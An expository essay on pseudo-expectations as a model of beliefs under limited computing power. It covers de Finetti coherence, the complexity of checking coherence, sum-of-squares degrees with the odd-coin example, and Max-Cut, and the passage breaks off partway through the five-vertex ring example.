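# Pseudo-expectations: how a reasoner with limited computing power can hold partly coherent beliefs

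## Coherent beliefs and why they can be too costly to compute

A pseudo-expectation is a list of estimated averages that passes many of the consistency tests of probability theory, even though there may be no probability distribution with those averages. Computer scientists use pseudo-expectations to design and analyse algorithms for hard optimisation problems. They can also model partial rationality, because a reasoner with limited computing power can sometimes compute a pseudo-expectation when fully consistent beliefs would take too much computation. Explanations of full consistency usually start with bets.

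### Expectations as betting prices

In the 1930s, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti treated a degree of belief as a price. A gamble is a payoff that depends on an uncertain outcome and may be positive or negative. For each gamble X, the reasoner names one price, E[X], at which she will buy or sell any quantity a bookmaker chooses. If the gamble pays 1 when a sentence is true and 0 otherwise, its price is the probability she gives to the sentence.

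De Finetti called a list of prices coherent if no finite set of bets at those prices loses the reasoner money in every possible outcome. Suppose she prices "the river floods" at 0.8, "the bridge closes" at 0.3, and "if the river floods, the bridge closes" at 0.6. The conditional counts as true if the river doesn't flood or the bridge closes. Any two of these prices are coherent together, but all three are not. Let each ticket pay 1 if its claim is true. A bookmaker can sell her the flood and conditional tickets and buy the bridge ticket from her. She pays a net 0.8 + 0.6 − 0.3 = 1.1 and gets back at most a net 1, so she loses money in every outcome.

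| Outcome | Flood ticket | Conditional ticket | Bridge ticket (she pays) | Result after the 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood, bridge closes | +1 | +1 | −1 | −0.1 |
| Flood, bridge stays open | +1 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |
| No flood, bridge closes | 0 | +1 | −1 | −1.1 |
| No flood, bridge stays open | 0 | +1 | 0 | −0.1 |

She loses at least 0.1 whatever happens. Any price from 0.3 to 0.5 for the conditional would have kept her safe.

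In mathematics, an expectation is a linear rule that gives each quantity its average value under some probability distribution. With finitely many outcomes, prices are coherent, meaning that no bet at those prices loses in every outcome, exactly when they are expectations under a single probability distribution. If some distribution has the stated prices as its averages, every bet at those prices averages zero under that distribution, and a bet that averages zero can't lose in every outcome. For the converse, each outcome gives a point in space whose coordinates are the gambles' payoffs in that outcome. The averages under all possible distributions fill the smallest convex region that contains these points. If the point given by the stated prices lies outside that region, a plane separates the two, and the coefficients of the plane are the stakes of a bet that the reasoner is sure to lose.

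### The unknown digit of π

Everything above depends on which outcomes count as possible. In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage illustrated the difficulty with a person who must bet on a remote digit of π. The digit is not random. If it is 7, a ticket on 7 pays 1 in every outcome that logic allows, so selling the ticket for less than 1 guarantees a loss. If it is any other digit, buying the ticket at any price above 0 guarantees a loss. To be coherent, the person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation costs more than the bet could win.

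The same conclusion follows from rules about sentences, without any bets. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, starts from three rules: a trivial truth has probability 1, equivalent sentences have equal probability, and the probability of A is that of "A and B" plus that of "A and not B". Given the axioms of arithmetic, every theorem is equivalent to a trivial truth, so every theorem has probability 1. Yet most people asked about the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π would give each possible value a probability of about one in ten, and mathematicians make sharper guesses of the same kind. Before anyone has tried any divisors, a reasonable probability that a large number N is prime is about 1/ln N, or roughly 1 in 230 for a number near 10¹⁰⁰. A coherent reasoner can't make such guesses. She can learn from new facts, but she can't change her mind by thinking longer, which is how people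 mostly change their minds about mathematics. She lacks what philosophers and computer scientists call logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one knows but that one has not worked out.

Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience, because most formal accounts of knowledge imply that an agent knows every consequence of what she knows. Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* uses an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Most people can quickly say whether 43 × 37 = 1591, but far fewer can quickly give the prime factors of 1591, even though the two answers have the same content. A coherent reasoner has to assign probability 1 to both answers, however long the factoring takes her.

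Coherence could still be an ideal even if nobody can reach it. Christensen (2007), in *Does Murphy’s Law Apply in Epistemology?*, has some sympathy with this view and compares coherence to perfect efficiency in a car, which is impossible but still worth approaching. He then raises a different problem for it. Suppose a logician correctly proves a theorem T and checks the proof several times. She knows that she sometimes makes mistakes, so she should give some small credence to having made one here and believed something false. That would mean T is false, so she must also give some credence to "not T", and her confidence in T falls below the 1 that coherence requires. In a stronger version, a trusted colleague tells her that her coffee contained a drug that distorts the reasoning of 99% of those who take it, without their noticing. Even if she belongs to the immune 1%, it would be irrational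 for her to stay certain of T.

Her doubt about T also affects her beliefs about everyday matters. If C is any ordinary claim, then "not T, or C" is logically equivalent to C. Either she gives these equivalent sentences different probabilities, or she gives them the same probability and some probabilities that ought to add up do not. I think Christensen's argument is right as far as it goes, but it concerns self-doubt, and it would apply even to a reasoner with unlimited computing power who merely suspected herself of error. Savage's difficulty concerns the amount of computation required.

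Several writers have tried to loosen the standard instead. Ian Hacking, also in 1967, proposed to count as possible whatever the reasoner has not yet ruled out. A bet is then a sure loss only if it loses in every case she still considers possible, so someone who has not computed the digit may assign probability 0.1 to each of the ten possible values. Haim Gaifman later developed a related idea, in which the reasoner assigns probabilities to a limited set of sentences and has to respect only the deductions she can make within it. Both proposals allow the π bettor's probabilities. Hacking's, at least, is very easy to satisfy, because a person who has hardly thought at all has ruled out hardly anything.

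Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, group the earlier replies to Savage into two strategies. The first is to relax the rules about which combinations of sentences must have probabilities, as Hacking and Gaifman do. Seidenfeld et al. trace the second to the statistician I. J. Good and his "Statistician's Stooge", an imaginary assistant who withholds part of the information. The reasoner can then treat the digit as an ordinary unknown quantity, but only by ignoring the definition of π, which is evidence she has.

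Building on their work from 1999, they propose accepting that the π bettor is incoherent and measuring how incoherent she is. Their measure, the rate of incoherence, compares the loss that a bookmaker can guarantee with the size of the stakes. If the digit is in fact 7, a reasoner who sells the ticket on 7 for 0.5 is sure to lose 0.5, and one who sells it for 0.9 is sure to lose only 0.1. This partly explains what Christensen's idea of coming closer to the ideal could mean, but the reasoner can't tell how close she is, because that also requires knowing the digit.

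### What it costs to check coherence

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need, shows that the difficulty with a single digit of π is general and arises even for ordinary finite puzzles.

Complexity theorists ask how the number of steps in a computation grows with the size n of the problem. They call an algorithm efficient, or polynomial-time, if the number of steps stays below some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. An algorithm that needs 2ⁿ steps is practical only for small problems. Aaronson contrasts multiplication with factoring. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps, but for factoring an n-digit number, the number of steps in the fastest known method grows roughly like 2 to the power of the cube root of n.

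P is the class of problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve. NP is the class of problems for which a polynomial-time algorithm can check a proposed solution, whether or not one can find it. Sudoku is the usual example, since a completed grid is easy to check. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Nobody has proved that P and NP differ, but nearly all complexity theorists assume they do.

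The standard NP-complete problem is satisfiability. A formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins variables or negated variables with "or", as in "not x₇, or x₁₅, or x₁₈". The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. If no assignment does, the formula is unsatisfiable.

In 1986 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson asked a probabilistic version of the question, which is whether any distribution over the 2ⁿ truth assignments gives each clause its stated probability. His question is de Finetti's coherence test for a finite list of prices, and Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou proved it NP-complete in *Probabilistic Satisfiability* (1988). (The numbers 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6 in the flood example are from Nilsson's illustration.)

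Checking whether the probabilities stated for a set of clauses are coherent is NP-hard, because satisfiability is a special case. If every stated probability is 1, a distribution fits exactly when some assignment makes all the clauses true. The problem is also in NP, even though a distribution over 2ⁿ assignments is an exponentially long list of numbers. If m clauses have coherent probabilities, some distribution that fits them puts weight on at most m + 1 assignments, and those assignments and their weights are a short certificate of coherence.

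One might suspect that all the difficulty comes from satisfiability and none from the probabilities. A further result of Georgakopoulos and colleagues tells against this. When every clause has at most two variables, ordinary satisfiability is easy, and yet the coherence check remains NP-complete. Their proof uses the problem of colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match:

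- For each point, introduce three sentences, "this point is red", "this point is green" and "this point is blue", and give each probability 1/3.
- Give probability 1 to the clauses that forbid a point to have two colours, and to the clauses that forbid linked points to share one.

The three colour sentences for a point exclude each other and their probabilities add up to 1, so the point has exactly one colour in every assignment with positive weight. Each such assignment is therefore a legal colouring. Conversely, rotating the three colours of any legal colouring gives three versions of it, and giving each version weight 1/3 produces a distribution that fits the stated probabilities. So the stated probabilities are coherent exactly when the network has a three-colouring. Deciding that is NP-complete, even though the list contains only probabilities of single sentences and of pairs.

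Coherence is easy to check in some special cases. For example, Georgakopoulos and colleagues give a polynomial-time method for two-variable clauses whose pattern of connections has no loops, and for a somewhat wider class of patterns that can be drawn in the plane. For the general case, they reduce the coherence check to maximum satisfiability, the problem of finding an assignment that maximizes the total weight of the true clauses, given a weight for each clause.

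Because of this reduction, the bookmaker may find it hard to confirm that the stakes he has picked guarantee the reasoner a loss. He must know the most that the reasoner could collect under any assignment, and finding that amount is a maximum satisfiability problem with the stakes as weights, which is NP-hard even for clauses of two variables. So a coherent list of prices always has a short certificate, while an incoherent list may have none that anyone can check quickly. Computing the rate of incoherence exactly is at least as hard as deciding coherence, because a rate of zero means the prices are coherent.

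### Formulas with no solution, or only one

So far, the reasoner has had to check prices that someone else stated. She might do better by choosing her own. Suppose she knows that a certain formula is true and wants her expectations to reflect this by giving each of its clauses expectation 1.

For each clause i of the formula, the quantity Cᵢ is 1 when an assignment makes the clause true and 0 otherwise. An exactly coherent expectation E gives averages under some probability distribution over assignments. If E[Cᵢ] = 1 for every i, then every assignment with positive probability makes every clause true, because any probability on an assignment where Cᵢ is 0 would bring its average below 1. At least one assignment has positive probability, so the formula has a solution. Conversely, if the formula has a solution, giving each quantity its value at that solution defines a coherent expectation with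 E[Cᵢ] = 1 for every i. Such an expectation therefore exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable. A procedure that always returned one, or correctly reported that none exists, would decide satisfiability, and if it ran in polynomial time, P would equal NP.

The problem remains hard even if the procedure can return arbitrary numbers for unsatisfiable formulas. Suppose we use it to compute E[x₁], where x₁ is 1 if true and 0 if false. If the formula has a solution, then an answer of at least 1/2 means some solution has x₁ true, and a lower answer means some solution has x₁ false. We set x₁ accordingly, simplify the formula, and repeat for each remaining variable. After n runs, one per variable, we have either found a solution or have an assignment that fails a clause, which shows that the formula had none. This method still works if each answer is off by almost 1/2, so even approximating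 a coherent expectation is hard.

In a formula on two variables, x and y, the clauses "x or y", "x or not y" and "not x or y" each rule out one of the four assignments, leaving only the one where both variables are true. Adding "not x or not y" rules out that one as well. Every assignment makes exactly three of the four clauses true, so a reasoner who pays 1 for a ticket on each clause, which returns 1 if the clause is true, spends 4 and gets back 3. This is easy to see with two variables, but with thousands the reasoner may be able to verify that she accepts each clause and still have no practical way to discover that the clauses can't all be true.

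The case of a single solution is in some ways more troubling, because a coherent expectation does exist. In *A different type of pseudo*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak considers a formula with exactly one solution and an observer who would like to say that x₇ is true with probability 60%. This seems sensible, because the formula fixes x₇ but the observer may have no feasible way to find its value. Yet she can see that each clause must hold, and a distribution that gives each clause probability 1 has to put all its weight on the one solution. To hold the only exactly coherent expectation that respects the clauses, she would therefore have to solve the problem, and her probability for x₇ would be 0 or 1 instead of 60%.

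Requiring a reasoner's estimates to fit some distribution over assignments is weaker than requiring them to fit a distribution over solutions. A reasoner who treats every variable as an independent fair coin meets the weaker requirement with almost no computation. She gives probability 7/8 to each clause with three different variables, since one of the eight ways to set them makes the clause false, and no bookmaker who must allow for all 2ⁿ assignments can guarantee himself a profit from her. But she knows that the clauses are true, and she ignores this in her estimates. The stronger requirement would make her use that knowledge, but no efficient procedure can always meet it unless P equals NP.

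Barak keeps the clauses but drops the requirement that expected values be averages under an actual probability distribution. The reasoner still has a linear rule that assigns an expected value to each quantity in some class of simple ones, and the rule must respect every lower bound that an observer with limited computing power could deduce from the clauses. Writing such a rule as a weighted sum over assignments may require some negative weights. The observer can now assign her 60%, and Barak notes that she can even hold expectations about the "solutions" of an unsatisfiable formula, as long as she cannot deduce the contradiction with the computing power she has.

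A compromise of this kind could work if the rules of deduction limited how far easy steps can chain together. Without such a limit, a reasoner who accepts every easy step might have to accept everything that follows, including the hard deductions. Aaronson discusses a similar limit on functions. In 1965 Alan Cobham wrote down a few rules for building efficiently computable functions out of simpler ones, with a limit on how fast the results may grow. Every function built this way is computable in polynomial time. Choosing a limit for beliefs means deciding which consistency tests a reasoner should still have to pass when she lacks the computing power to pass them all.

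## An odd number of coins split evenly: the pseudo-expectation defined

The sum-of-squares method keeps only the tests that check whether a reasoner gives negative estimates to squares of polynomials, up to a fixed degree. Such an estimate is a mistake because the square of a real number is never negative, so its average can't be either. A polynomial is a sum of terms such as 3, −2x₁ or 5x₁x₂. Its degree is the largest number of variables multiplied together in one term, so x₁x₂ and x₁² both have degree 2. Three coins are enough to show which errors these tests catch and which they miss.

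### Estimates for an impossible split

Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ stand for three coins, each +1 for heads and −1 for tails. Someone tells a reasoner that the coins split evenly between heads and tails, so x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 0. This is impossible, because the sum of three odd numbers is odd. Suppose she doesn't notice and tries to estimate the average of a polynomial p in x₁, x₂ and x₃. We write her estimate as Ẽ[p], read "E-tilde of p".

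She has no reason to favour heads over tails, so she sets Ẽ[xᵢ] = 0 for each coin. To find an estimate for the product of two coins, she squares the sum. Each xᵢ² is 1, so

(x₁ + x₂ + x₃)² = 3 + 2(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃).

She believes the left side is 0. If she treats the three pairs alike, she must estimate each product as −1/2, since 3 + 2 × 3 × (−1/2) = 0. Her estimates for all other polynomials of degree up to 2 follow by addition. For example, Ẽ[(x₁ − x₂)²] = 1 + 1 − 2 × (−1/2) = 3.

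To catch her with a square of degree 2, someone would need a polynomial p = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ with Ẽ[p²] below zero. Multiplying out p² and putting in her estimates gives

Ẽ[p²] = a² + ½[(b₁ − b₂)² + (b₁ − b₃)² + (b₂ − b₃)²],

which is never negative, so there is no such polynomial.

Her estimates are a pseudo-expectation of degree 2. Barak and Steurer (2014), in *Sum-of-Squares Proofs and the Quest toward Optimal Algorithms*, define a pseudo-expectation of degree d, for an even number d, as a linear rule Ẽ that gives a number to every polynomial of degree at most d and has two properties:

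- Ẽ[1] = 1.
- Ẽ[p²] ≥ 0 for every polynomial p of degree at most d/2.

Every genuine expectation has these properties at every degree. The coins show that a rule can have them without being a genuine expectation.

A pseudo-expectation satisfies the constraint P = 0, meaning that the reasoner believes it, if Ẽ[qP] = 0 for every polynomial q such that qP has degree at most d. Requiring only Ẽ[P] = 0 would be too weak, because three independent fair coins have an average sum of 0 even though their sum is never 0. For the fair coins, the average of x₁(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) is 1, while the reasoner's estimate is 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 = 0. Her estimates therefore satisfy the constraint at degree 2. They also satisfy xᵢ² = 1 for each coin, which expresses that xᵢ is +1 or −1.

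### The moment matrix

The squares condition covers infinitely many polynomials, but she can check all of them at once. She lists the terms of degree up to d/2 and makes a table of her estimates for the product of each pair of terms. This table is the moment matrix. For the three coins at degree 2 it has four rows:

| | 1 | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **x₁** | 0 | 1 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
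| **x₂** | 0 | −1/2 | 1 | −1/2 |
| **x₃** | 0 | −1/2 | −1/2 | 1 |

The squares condition holds exactly when this matrix has no negative eigenvalue. An eigenvector is a list of coefficients that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. If p is the polynomial with those coefficients, Ẽ[p²] is the eigenvalue times the sum of the squared coefficients, so a negative eigenvalue would give a square with a negative estimate. The constant polynomial 1 has eigenvalue 1, and x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃ each have eigenvalue 3/2. The polynomial x₁ + x₂ + x₃ has eigenvalue 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 = 0, because the reasoner is certain that the sum is 0.

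*The spectrum of the Grigoriev-Laurent pseudomoments* (Kunisky and Moore, 2022) has a picture that helps explain where the −1/2 comes from. Three arrows of length 1 run from the centre of an equilateral triangle to its corners. Any two meet at 120 degrees, and the cosine of that angle is −1/2. The arrows add up to zero, which three numbers equal to ±1 can't do, yet they pass every degree-2 test that coins would pass.

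### A price that guarantees a loss

Coins 1 and 2 disagree when their product is −1, so (1 − x₁x₂)/2 is 1 if they disagree and 0 if they match. The reasoner's estimate of this quantity is 3/4, and the same holds for the other two pairs. Each estimate is possible on its own, because a genuine distribution for two coins can give probability 3/8 to each of the two mixed results and 1/8 to each of the two matching ones. But over the three pairs she expects a total of 9/4 disagreements, and no outcome has more than two, because when two coins disagree the third must match one of them.

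A bookmaker can take her money using the quantity f = 1 + x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃. It is 4 when all three coins match and 0 otherwise, so the owner of a ticket that pays f never owes anything. But her estimate is Ẽ[f] = 1 − 3/2 = −1/2, so she would pay the bookmaker 1/2 to take the ticket, and she would then owe him another 4 if the coins all matched. She loses at least 1/2 in every outcome, so she is incoherent by de Finetti's standard.

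The tests of degree 2 miss this because f is not a sum of squares of polynomials of degree 1, even after replacing each xᵢ² by 1. In f², a product such as x₁x₂ · x₁x₃ reduces to x₂x₃, and collecting terms gives f² = 4f, so f = (f/2)² on ±1 values. Since f/2 has degree 2, its square has degree 4, and a pseudo-expectation of degree 4 must give f an estimate of at least 0. The estimates for the three products must then add up to at least −1, as they do for real coins. Hers add up to −3/2, so no pseudo-expectation of degree 4 can include them.

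### Negative probabilities

Any pseudo-expectation on ±1 variables can be written as a weighted sum over outcomes, as long as some weights may be negative. For the three coins, the weights can be −1/16 on each of the two unanimous outcomes and 3/16 on each of the other six, which add up to 1. Coins 1 and 2 match in both unanimous outcomes and in two of the mixed ones, and they differ in the other four. The weighted average of x₁x₂ is therefore (−2 + 6 − 12)/16 = −1/2, as required.

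The weights also explain the bad price of −1/2, since f pays 4 when all three coins match, and that case has total weight −1/8. Other weights are possible, because the reasoner has no estimate for x₁x₂x₃ at degree 2, and each choice of that estimate gives different weights. But the weights of the two unanimous outcomes always total −1/8, so at least one of them is negative.

A weight of −1/16 can't be a frequency, because frequencies are never negative. In the introduction to a seminar, *Sum of Squares* (2014), Barak remarks that negative probabilities are reminiscent of quantum information theory. He proposes treating the estimates as the beliefs of an observer with limited computing power. Under that interpretation, the −1/8 doesn't contradict anything an observer limited to degree 2 can deduce, because she can't prove that f is nonnegative.

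Barak compares this with the early calculus, in which mathematicians reasoned with infinitely small quantities that don't exist among the real numbers, yet reached many correct conclusions. He suggests that their methods of proof were too weak to distinguish the real numbers from a system with such quantities added. Similarly, a conclusion about distributions that has a low-degree proof also holds for pseudo-expectations of high enough degree.

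*A different type of pseudo* gives this observer concrete rules of deduction. From P ≥ 0 and Q ≥ 0 she may deduce that P + Q ≥ 0 and PQ ≥ 0, and she may use the fact that a square is nonnegative, as long as the degrees stay low. Multiplying two inequalities adds their degrees, so the limit on degree stops her from chaining easy steps into hard deductions. Barak hopes that in some settings these rules capture everything any efficient observer could deduce.

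### More coins

For three coins, raising the degree from 2 to 4 was enough to expose the mistake. A larger odd number of coins requires a much higher degree.

Let n be odd, and suppose the reasoner believes that x₁ + … + xₙ = 0. She treats all coins alike, so her estimate for a product of k different coins depends only on k. Call it aₖ. It is 0 for odd k, because she also treats heads and tails alike. To find the others, she takes a product of k coins, with k odd, and multiplies it by the sum of all n coins. Each of the k coins in the product cancels its own factor and leaves a product of k − 1 coins. Each of the other n − k coins makes a product of k + 1. Her estimate for the total must be 0, so

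k·aₖ₋₁ + (n − k)·aₖ₊₁ = 0.

Since a₀ = 1, setting k = 1 gives a₂ = −1/(n − 1) for two coins, and setting k = 3 gives a₄ = 3/((n − 1)(n − 3)) for four. When n = 5, these estimates are −1/4 and 3/8.

For an even number of coins, the same formulas give true averages. If exactly two of four coins show heads, each coin matches one of the other three and differs from two, so the average product of two coins is (1 − 2)/3 = −1/3, which agrees with −1/(n − 1). With two coins, the average is −1. The reasoner's −1/2 for three coins comes from putting n = 3 into this formula, though it gives an average over real outcomes only when n is even.

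Her error also stays at a quarter of a pair as n grows. She gives each pair a probability of n/(2(n − 1)) of disagreeing, which adds up to n²/4 expected disagreements, but at most (n² − 1)/4 can occur. With 101 coins, she expects 2,550.25 disagreeing pairs when at most 2,550 are possible. A bookmaker who bets the same stake on every pair can still guarantee a profit, but it is only a quarter of one ticket's payout across thousands of tickets.

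The estimates cannot satisfy the rule above at every degree. When k = n, it gives n·aₙ₋₁ = 0, but aₙ₋₁ is not 0. This contradiction involves a product of n coins multiplied by the sum, so it has degree n + 1. Below that degree, the estimates satisfy the linear rules. The squares condition is harder to check, but Monique Laurent proved in 2003 that it also holds, so these estimates form a pseudo-expectation of degree n − 1 for every odd n ≥ 3. Dima Grigoriev had proved essentially the same result in 2001.

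Kunisky and Moore give a newer proof that finds every eigenvalue of the moment matrix. When the number of coins goes from n to n + 2, each old eigenvalue reappears multiplied by (n + 2)/(n + 1), and one new eigenvalue appears. The new one is a sum of squares of the estimates with positive weights, so it is positive, and no negative eigenvalue can appear as coins are added. For three coins the eigenvalues were 0, 1 and 3/2. For five, the matrix at degree 4 has sixteen rows, and its eigenvalues are 0, 5/4, 15/8 and the new 13/8. Laurent had noticed this pattern in computed examples but had not proved it.

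Grigoriev stated his theorem for a knapsack problem, in which some of n items of weight 1 must add up to r, which is not a whole number. In terms of coins, the claim is that exactly r of n coins show heads, and an even split is the case r = n/2. His bound, as *On the sum-of-squares degree of symmetric quadratic functions* (2016) gives it, is highest when r is near n/2. If r lies between k and n − k, a sum-of-squares proof that the claim is impossible needs degree at least 2k + 4, or about n if that is smaller. With 100 coins, the bound is degree 4 for "half a coin shows heads" and degree 8 for "two and a half coins show heads". *Sum of squares lower bounds from symmetry and a good story* (2017) notes that the bound is tight.

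The coins also show a limit to Barak's reading. Anyone who knows that a sum of 101 odd numbers is odd can reject the even split almost immediately. A sum-of-squares reasoner who knows only the equations doesn't have to reject it until her estimates reach degree 102. So the degree measures how hard a fact is to prove by one style of argument, and the same fact may be easy to prove by another. Barak himself says that some algebraic problems, such as factoring integers, have a special structure that makes it hard to believe any generic algorithm is the best one for them.

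### Beliefs and refutations

A refutation is a proof that a set of constraints has no solution. In the sum-of-squares system it is an identity that writes −1 as a sum of squares plus multiples of the constraints. If the constraints had a solution, the multiples would all be 0 there and the squares would be at least 0, so the right side could not equal −1. The three coins have a refutation of degree 4:

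−1 = 2(f/2)² − (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)² + multiples of the polynomials xᵢ² − 1.

We can check this by substituting the possible values, which make the last group 0. If all coins match, f is 4 and the right side is 8 − 9 = −1. Otherwise, f is 0 and the right side is 0 − 1 = −1.

A refutation of degree d rules out any pseudo-expectation of degree d that satisfies the constraints, because applying Ẽ to both sides of the refutation would give −1 on the left and a nonnegative number on the right. Barak and Steurer prove that if no refutation of degree d exists, such a pseudo-expectation does, provided the constraints explicitly bound the size of the variables. The coin constraints meet this condition because they make the squares of the variables add up to n.

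The proof of the converse uses a separating plane, like the proof in the last section that coherent prices come from a distribution. The polynomials that can be written as a sum of squares plus multiples of the constraints, with no term above degree d, form a convex set. If there is no refutation, −1 lies outside this set, and a plane separates the two. The coefficients of the plane, rescaled to give the polynomial 1 the value 1, are the estimates of a pseudo-expectation. The estimates of squares are nonnegative because the set contains all squares of degree at most d. For any multiple qP of a constraint within the degree limit, the set contains both qP and −qP, so the estimate of qP must be 0. The bound on the variables rules out the case in which −1 lies exactly on the edge of the set.

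Proofs by squares are much older than pseudo-expectations. David Hilbert showed in 1888 that some polynomials that are never negative are not sums of squares of polynomials. Theodore Motzkin found the example 1 + x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² in the 1960s. It is never negative because the average of its first three terms is at least their geometric mean, x²y². Jean-Louis Krivine and Gilbert Stengle later proved that every system of polynomial equations without a real solution has a refutation, though its degree may be very high.

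Several people devised the algorithm independently. Naum Shor described a version in 1987, and Yurii Nesterov, Pablo Parrilo and Jean Bernard Lasserre developed others around 2000. At about the same time, Grigoriev and Nicolai Vorobjov were studying how high the degree of a refutation must be. Researchers took years to connect the two lines of work, and Barak recalls that people were still rediscovering some of Grigoriev's results in Lasserre's language a decade later.

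### The cost of each degree

To find a pseudo-expectation, the reasoner treats the entries of the moment matrix as unknowns. The constraints give linear equations between them, and the matrix must have no negative eigenvalue. This is a semidefinite program, a kind of optimisation problem that can be solved efficiently, for example by the ellipsoid method. The method starts with a region large enough to contain every acceptable matrix and tests the matrix at its centre. If that matrix has a negative eigenvalue, the eigenvector gives a polynomial whose square has a negative estimate. The method then discards the part of the region where matrices give that square a negative estimate, and repeats the test on a smaller region.

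For each failure, the reasoner can therefore quickly find a square with a negative estimate. Under exact coherence, a bookmaker might be unable to confirm that his stakes guaranteed a loss, even after he had picked them.

The number of steps grows roughly like n to a fixed multiple of d, which is polynomial in n for any fixed degree. The powers rise fast, though. For 100 variables that each have two possible values, the sizes are:

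| Degree | Rows in the moment matrix | Separate estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 101 | 5,051 |
| 4 | 5,051 | 4,087,976 |
| 6 | 166,751 | 1,271,427,896 |
| 200 | about 1.27 × 10³⁰ | about 1.27 × 10³⁰ |

At degree 6 the matrix has almost 28 billion entries, and solving the program takes far more memory than storing those entries. Barak estimated that it would take roughly a petabyte, or a million gigabytes. He also said that he and Steurer had trouble running an unoptimised program with only 16 variables at degree 4 on a university cluster. Interest in higher degrees is mostly theoretical. If degree 4 or 6 solves a problem in principle, someone may find a faster algorithm that uses the same idea without building the whole matrix.

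The last row of the table is degree 2n, where a pseudo-expectation on n two-valued variables always agrees with an actual probability distribution. For each outcome, there is a polynomial of degree n that is 1 at that outcome and 0 at all the others. For three heads, it is (1 + x₁)(1 + x₂)(1 + x₃)/8. Because this polynomial is only ever 0 or 1, it equals its own square, which has degree 2n, so its estimate can't be negative. These estimates add up to 1 over all outcomes, so they are ordinary probabilities. At this degree, the reasoner has to keep as many estimates as there are outcomes, which saves nothing over listing the probability of each outcome.

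Some errors disappear at a lower degree. Kunisky and Moore report that, for an odd number n of coins, the estimates for pairs match those of a genuine distribution at degree n + 1, although estimates for larger groups may not. The even split of 101 coins therefore fails at degree 102, well below 202.

### Very large numbers in proofs

For some years, papers in the field claimed that a computer can find a refutation of fixed degree in polynomial time whenever one exists. Ryan O'Donnell pointed out a gap in this claim in a 2017 paper. The degree limits how many coefficients a proof has but not how large they are. He gave a system of constraints with ordinary-sized numbers in which a certain polynomial has a degree-2 proof of nonnegativity, but every such proof contains coefficients with exponentially many digits, so the ellipsoid method can't produce one in polynomial time.

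The difficulty affects proofs more than beliefs. When the variables are ±1, the squares condition keeps every estimate for a product between −1 and 1, so a pseudo-expectation never needs huge numbers. But a numerical method meets the constraints only to within a small error. If every refutation has enormous coefficients, estimates can pass every test to any practical number of decimal places even though no exact pseudo-expectation exists. The reasoner would then hold beliefs that she should have rejected at her own degree.

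O'Donnell showed that proofs stay reasonably small if the only constraints limit each variable to two values. He asked whether this still holds when there are other constraints too, and Raghavendra and Weitz (2017) proved in *On the Bit Complexity of Sum-of-Squares Proofs* that it doesn't always. In their example with n two-valued variables, a polynomial has a proof of degree 2, but every proof of degree less than about √n has enormous coefficients.

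They also found conditions that guarantee small proofs. These cover many standard problems, including finding large groups of mutually linked points in a network and splitting a network into two balanced parts with few links between them. But the conditions require a rich set of solutions, so they don't cover refutations, which prove that a system has no solutions and matter most for beliefs about impossible things. In *Monomial-size vs. Bit-complexity in Sums-of-Squares and Polynomial Calculus* (2021), Tuomas Hakoniemi showed that refutations have the same problem by constructing constraints whose refutations can have few terms but must have exponentially many digits. His constraints do not come from any list of clauses, so they don't show whether the formulas of the last section have this problem.

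The first positive results for refutations are recent. In *On the Degree Automatability of Sum-of-Squares Proofs*, Bortolotti, Mastrolilli and Vargas (2025) replaced the conditions of Raghavendra and Weitz with a more general condition that also works for systems without solutions. They used it to show that a computer can find low-degree refutations in polynomial time for several broad classes of constraint problems. Other algorithms could already solve all of these classes efficiently. For constraint problems in general, no one knows whether a polynomial-time algorithm can decide if a refutation of a given fixed degree exists.

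## Max-Cut: acting and updating on beliefs that fit no distribution

A pseudo-expectation can guide a reasoner to good decisions even when no probability distribution has its values. The standard example is Max-Cut. A graph is a set of points (vertices), with lines (edges) joining some pairs of them. The task is to split the vertices into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. Finding the best split is NP-hard.

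Let xᵢ be +1 or −1, depending on the side of vertex i. The edge between i and j crosses when xᵢxⱼ = −1, so the number of crossing edges is the sum of (1 − xᵢxⱼ)/2 over all edges. This sum is a polynomial of degree 2, so the reasoner can use a semidefinite program to find the degree-2 pseudo-expectation that gives this number the highest estimate. Her estimate is never below the true maximum, because the best split defines a genuine expectation that she could have chosen. It can be above the maximum, as it was for the three coins, an example equivalent to Max-Cut on a triangle.

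### Five vertices in a ring

Suppose five vertices form a ring, with edges 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–5 and 5–1. The product of xᵢxⱼ over the five edges is 1, because each vertex appears twice. An even number of edges must therefore cross, so at most 4 can. Putting vertices 1 and 3 on one side and the rest on the other makes 4 edges cross.

The degree-2 beliefs can be found by giving each vertex an arrow of length 1 in the plane, turned 144 degrees from the arrow before it. Five turns lead back to the first arrow, so every pair of neighbours is 144 degrees apart. Ẽ[xᵢ] is 0, and Ẽ[xᵢxⱼ] is the cosine of the angle between arrows i and j, which is −0.809 for neighbours and 0.309 for other pairs. These estimates pass the squares test because the estimate for the square of b₁x₁ + … + b₅x₅ is the squared length of the same combination of arrows, which is never negative. The reasoner gives each edge a probability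 of (1 + 0.809)/2, or about 0.905, of crossing, so it expects 4.52 crossing edges.

No pseudo-expectation of degree 2 gives more. If c is the cosine of 36 degrees, about 0.809, then

c(x₁² + … + x₅²) + x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄ + x₄x₅ + x₅x₁

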